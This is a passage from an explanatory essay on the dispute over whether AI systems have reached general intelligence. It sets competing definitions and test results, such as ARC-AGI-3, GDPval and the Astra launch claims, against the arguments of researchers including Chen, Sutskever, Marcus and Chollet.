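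Tests in three homes can show that a robot works outside its training sites, but not what share of homes it could handle. A robot that could cope with only 37 per cent of homes would still do its chores in all three about one time in 20, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. Repeating the chores in the same homes wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is about the homes nobody has tried. Physical Intelligence also did the testing itself, so a trial by outsiders in a few dozen homes would be more informative than many further runs of this kind.

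The experiments also examined how the number of different places in training affects performance in new homes. A steady improvement would not establish whether the robot had learned generally. Training in more places might teach a robot to figure out any new room, or it might just make a new kitchen more likely to resemble one the robot has seen. Testing the robot in a workshop or a hospital ward would distinguish these possibilities better than testing it in another kitchen.

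A year after *π0.5*, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that robots still struggle in unstructured environments. It lists self-driving vehicles as a notable exception, with large-scale deployment and promising early safety records. These vehicles meet new streets and unpredictable people every day, but they do one job that developers have worked on for many years, and roads have far more rules than kitchens. The separate-skills reading would predict this success, though a shared ability could also appear first where the data are best.

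### What each reading has to explain

GDPval covers 44 occupations, and no person is good at all of them. Its results are still limited evidence of a shared ability, because most of the tasks involve research and writing, and developers can hire professionals to produce more like them. The poor results on freelance projects are harder to reconcile with a shared ability. One possible explanation is that models may reason well in general but see, hear and operate software badly. If so, better perception should raise scores in architecture, animation and jewellery design together. The Center for AI Safety did see newer models improve in all three, but it chose one example from each, and none of Fable 5's results in them was good enough for a client.

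The contrast between mathematics and AI research fits the separate-skills reading better. Developers can automatically reward a model for a valid proof or working code, but they have no similar way to score its decision to persist with a promising idea. The Opus 4.8 agents were strong at work that can be scored automatically and weak at the rest. On the shared-ability reading, judgement should improve along with engineering, although the improvement might appear only at a higher level of ability.

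Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with newer models. They could also add a version in which a researcher makes only the large decisions, such as which hypothesis to pursue and when to start again, and the agent does the rest. If the resulting papers were good enough to publish, it would mean that the agents had mainly lacked direction; otherwise, it would mean that they had weaknesses beyond choosing what to work on.

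## What researchers conclude, and the definitions they use

In much of the dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), people accept roughly the same test results but start from different definitions, and some give no definition. For example, two researchers could read all the records of the Opus 4.8 agents' work, agree on each mistake, and still disagree about whether the agents were generally intelligent. One might think the agents had the intelligence and lacked only direction, while the other might think intelligence mostly means deciding what to try next.

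### The argument that AGI is already here

In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued that language models already have general intelligence. They are the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence as requiring both breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

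Their main argument is that we should judge models as we judge people. Everyone makes mistakes, misremembers things and knows almost nothing about most subjects, yet we don't conclude that people lack general intelligence. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too".

They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate San Diego study in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time.
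- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

The four academics think leading models have reached the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly any person reaches it.

They also reject the objection that a general intelligence needs a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Later results count against the strong form of another objection, that models only recombine their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a gold-medal score on unpublished linguistics puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra proved results that mathematicians had left open.

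The argument is weaker on learning. The four say that companies distort the debate by demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual person. That is true of instant learning, but we do expect a new employee to pick up a firm's habits within a few weeks and still know them a year later. Their tiers mostly describe what a system can do when tested, so a model could pass the first two without ever being able to learn and remember in this way.

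### Announcements without a definition

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing on Astra on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

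Both have a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web (2026) reports that Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company built OpenAI's campus there. Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would follow. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the stock market reacted little to the announcement.

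Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false, but Astra's results can't have been Huang's original reason for thinking AGI was here. Semafor reported in April that he had recently said so, at a time when the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company did not formally claim in its launch materials to have reached AGI. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows with several steps. A system with these scores probably doesn't yet outperform people at most paid work, though settling the question would require human scores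 on the same tests.

Some of the launch figures also changed after publication. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a Fortune journalist compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered numbers. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent on launch day and later back to 4.2. A few of the changes helped competitors. A researcher at another company said scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch.

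### The argument that models have skills but generalise poorly

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with a student who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first.

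This is Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it. It could explain why a model can win programming contests, after heavy training on similar problems, and still be frustrating to work with. But Sutskever was speaking before the 2026 models appeared. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3. That result is hard to reconcile with a broad version of his claim, but it is compatible with a narrower one, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra was trained on similar games.

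Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they don't learn how the physical world behaves. He and Sutskever both run companies seeking a better approach, so these sceptics also have commercial interests.

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. His *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the day of the launch, accepts that the model seems to be a genuine advance. For nearly a decade he has campaigned for AI that represents the world in explicit symbols, and he takes Astra's compact notes on the games as vindication. For him the key question is how robust that ability is. He suspects that the model will have many problems with open-ended tasks and will do best where software can check the answer, the pattern Kirgis and colleagues found in the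 earlier Opus 4.8 agents.

Marcus has favoured systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods, but the notes may help his case less than he thinks. If Astra learned to write them through ordinary training, they would support his view that symbolic models of the world are useful but weaken the argument for designing such models in. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works.

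Marcus replied to Huang that the announcement came with "no evidence and no definitions", Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports. Marcus has proposed a standard himself. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus thinks Astra might manage one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

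Forrester rightly objects that several of these tasks test for superintelligence. Most people will never write an Oscar-winning screenplay, so failing to write one can't show that a system lacks general intelligence. The video-game task is much closer to what worries Marcus and Sutskever.

Many researchers expressed similar doubts in an earlier survey, published in March 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It had 475 respondents, most of them academics. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, 76 per cent said that it was unlikely or very unlikely. The survey predates the 2026 results, and the answers depend on what respondents counted as a current approach. Someone who expected AGI as soon as developers added lasting memory to a language model could have answered "unlikely", as could someone who expected nothing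 from language models.

### Learning any skill as efficiently as a person

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation considers Astra meaningful progress but not AGI, and this follows from the word "any" in its definition. ARC-AGI-3 tests how a system learns small, orderly games, and a system that learns those quickly could still be slow to learn other skills, such as bookkeeping or recognising a macrophage.

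Chollet's position since September is less clear than the foundation's. In April he said any rapid improvement in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI, and that improvement came within months. He reviewed the foundation's post about Astra before publication but didn't write it. The plainest statement came from his co-founder Mike Knoop, who wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

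Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told ACS (the Australian Computer Society) that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out much else. He thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. If so, no test could show that a system meets ARC Prize's definition, though finding one skill it learns much more slowly than people do would show that it falls short.

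The ARC Prize Foundation is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether a system can improve itself. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks could reasonably object that this raises the standard for AGI again, because few people have ever invented anything important and nobody has redesigned their own brain. The foundation aims to find what AI still can't do, so when one test stops being difficult, the next has to be harder. That is a good way to direct research, but it will always make AGI seem to depend on passing one more test.

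### Generality as a profile

*A Definition of AGI*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and others, scores AI systems against a well-educated adult instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. It gives equal weight to ten areas from an established theory of human mental abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent in total. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5, the best model the researchers tested, scored 57 per cent.

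GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored almost zero on storing long-term memories, although the total score doubled between them. The strictest shared-ability reading, in which one number determines every score, doesn't predict such uneven gains. However, the memory scores are low because a model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, which has little to do with its ability to learn.

Weighting the areas equally is a choice that affects how serious a gap looks. A model with full marks in nine areas and none for storing memories would score 90 per cent, but without outside notes it would have to start the same job afresh each session. Using human categories is also open to question, since such categories didn't fit the scores that Ilić and Gignac analysed. The 57 per cent score is for a model from August 2025, so it is weak evidence of how Astra would score.

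Dhar and colleagues object to any fixed list of important abilities. They call the assumption behind such lists stability, and argue that it fails when the world starts to demand something that isn't on the list. The breadth of performance that they want to measure instead takes more than an average score, because two models with the same average can fail in very different places. They therefore look at $\psi_M(h)$, the share of tasks of difficulty $h$ that model $M$ solves, and define its generality as

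$$\Gamma_M = \frac{1}{S_M}, \qquad S_M^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h}_M)^2\, \psi_M(h)\, dh,$$

where $\bar{h}_M$ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. A model whose successes are scattered over a wide range of difficulty has a large $S_M$ and so a low $\Gamma_M$. Three invented models show how this works when difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

| What the model solves | Average score | $\Gamma_M$ |
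|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 50% | 0.31 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 0.15 |
| Everything up to difficulty 1, nothing harder | 10% | 3.46 |

The first two models have the same average, but the first is twice as general, because you can rely on it for any task below a certain difficulty. People dislike that current models lack this kind of reliability. On the freelance projects, for example, the models' successes were scattered across easy and hard projects, if we measure difficulty by the time a person needs.

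The weakest model, in the last row, gets by far the highest value because it is perfectly predictable, even though it is nearly useless. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside the average, and reporting both would bring Dhar and colleagues partway back to a profile.

The machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan would drop more of these terms. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term and complains that people moved from "AI" to "AGI" and then "superintelligence" because the earlier word was no longer enough for them.

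### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which is linked to a research conference and journal on the subject, responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It acknowledges that no test is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, it relies instead on results from earlier GPT models.

It does the same for the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something its designers can't explain. When researchers proposed the test in 2001, they could usually trace a program's output to its code. The test may be too easy now. Bergen says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful", and if designers can't explain how their system does anything, almost any good poem it wrote would pass.

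The list also includes tests of everyday competence. In the coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, so a language model without a robot can't attempt it. In the employment test, a system has to do the jobs that people are paid for. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover only part of that test. The society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

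It also warns against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the September announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped formalise and verify it. Brockman's and Huang's claims were about Astra, so the evidence for them has to come from what Astra itself did.

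### Where the positions part

The same model can show little progress in breadth and a lot in learning efficiency. When Astra came out, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of many different tests, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web. (Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index the next day.) But on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, even with the standard harness. Someone who defines general intelligence by breadth would conclude that OpenAI had made little progress, while someone who defines it by how quickly a system learns would call the change enormous. More test results wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about which results matter.

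It is harder to decide whether general intelligence requires lasting memory. Henry Molaison, a patient known as H.M., lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, yet his scores on intelligence tests stayed above average. His case supports the San Diego academics, who could argue that a mind can be generally intelligent without storing anything new. But Molaison couldn't have learned a new profession, and he needed care for the rest of his life. If AGI means doing most paid work, as in OpenAI's Charter, or acquiring any skill that a person can, an AGI needs some way to keep what it learns.

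Whether a model that saves what it learned in outside files counts as retaining it depends on whether those files are considered part of the system. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level using a harness built by Nvidia. A harness can contain knowledge of the games as well as memory, so this result doesn't show that Opus 5 already had the missing ability. Researchers who want to know what language models can learn need to determine which part did the learning, though a company buying the whole system may not care.

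People also disagree about whether training on enough tasks would make a model general. Suppose a developer trains a model on 95 per cent of the tasks that an office now gives its staff, and each year one task in ten is replaced by one unlike anything in the training. If the model can do only the tasks it was trained on, the share it can handle after $n$ years is $0.95 \times 0.9^n$, or about 56 per cent after five. Someone who measures generality by breadth would call the model nearly general at the start, while Sutskever would cite the falling share as evidence that it was never general.

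The developer could keep the figure at 95 per cent by training the model on each new task as it appeared. The office would get much the same result as it would from a worker who learns. But the developer's staff would have noticed what had changed, gathered the examples and checked the results, so the ability to adapt would belong to the company and its model together. Patel doubts that this arrangement can keep up with everything specific to one workplace, while Amodei expects varied training to make it unnecessary.
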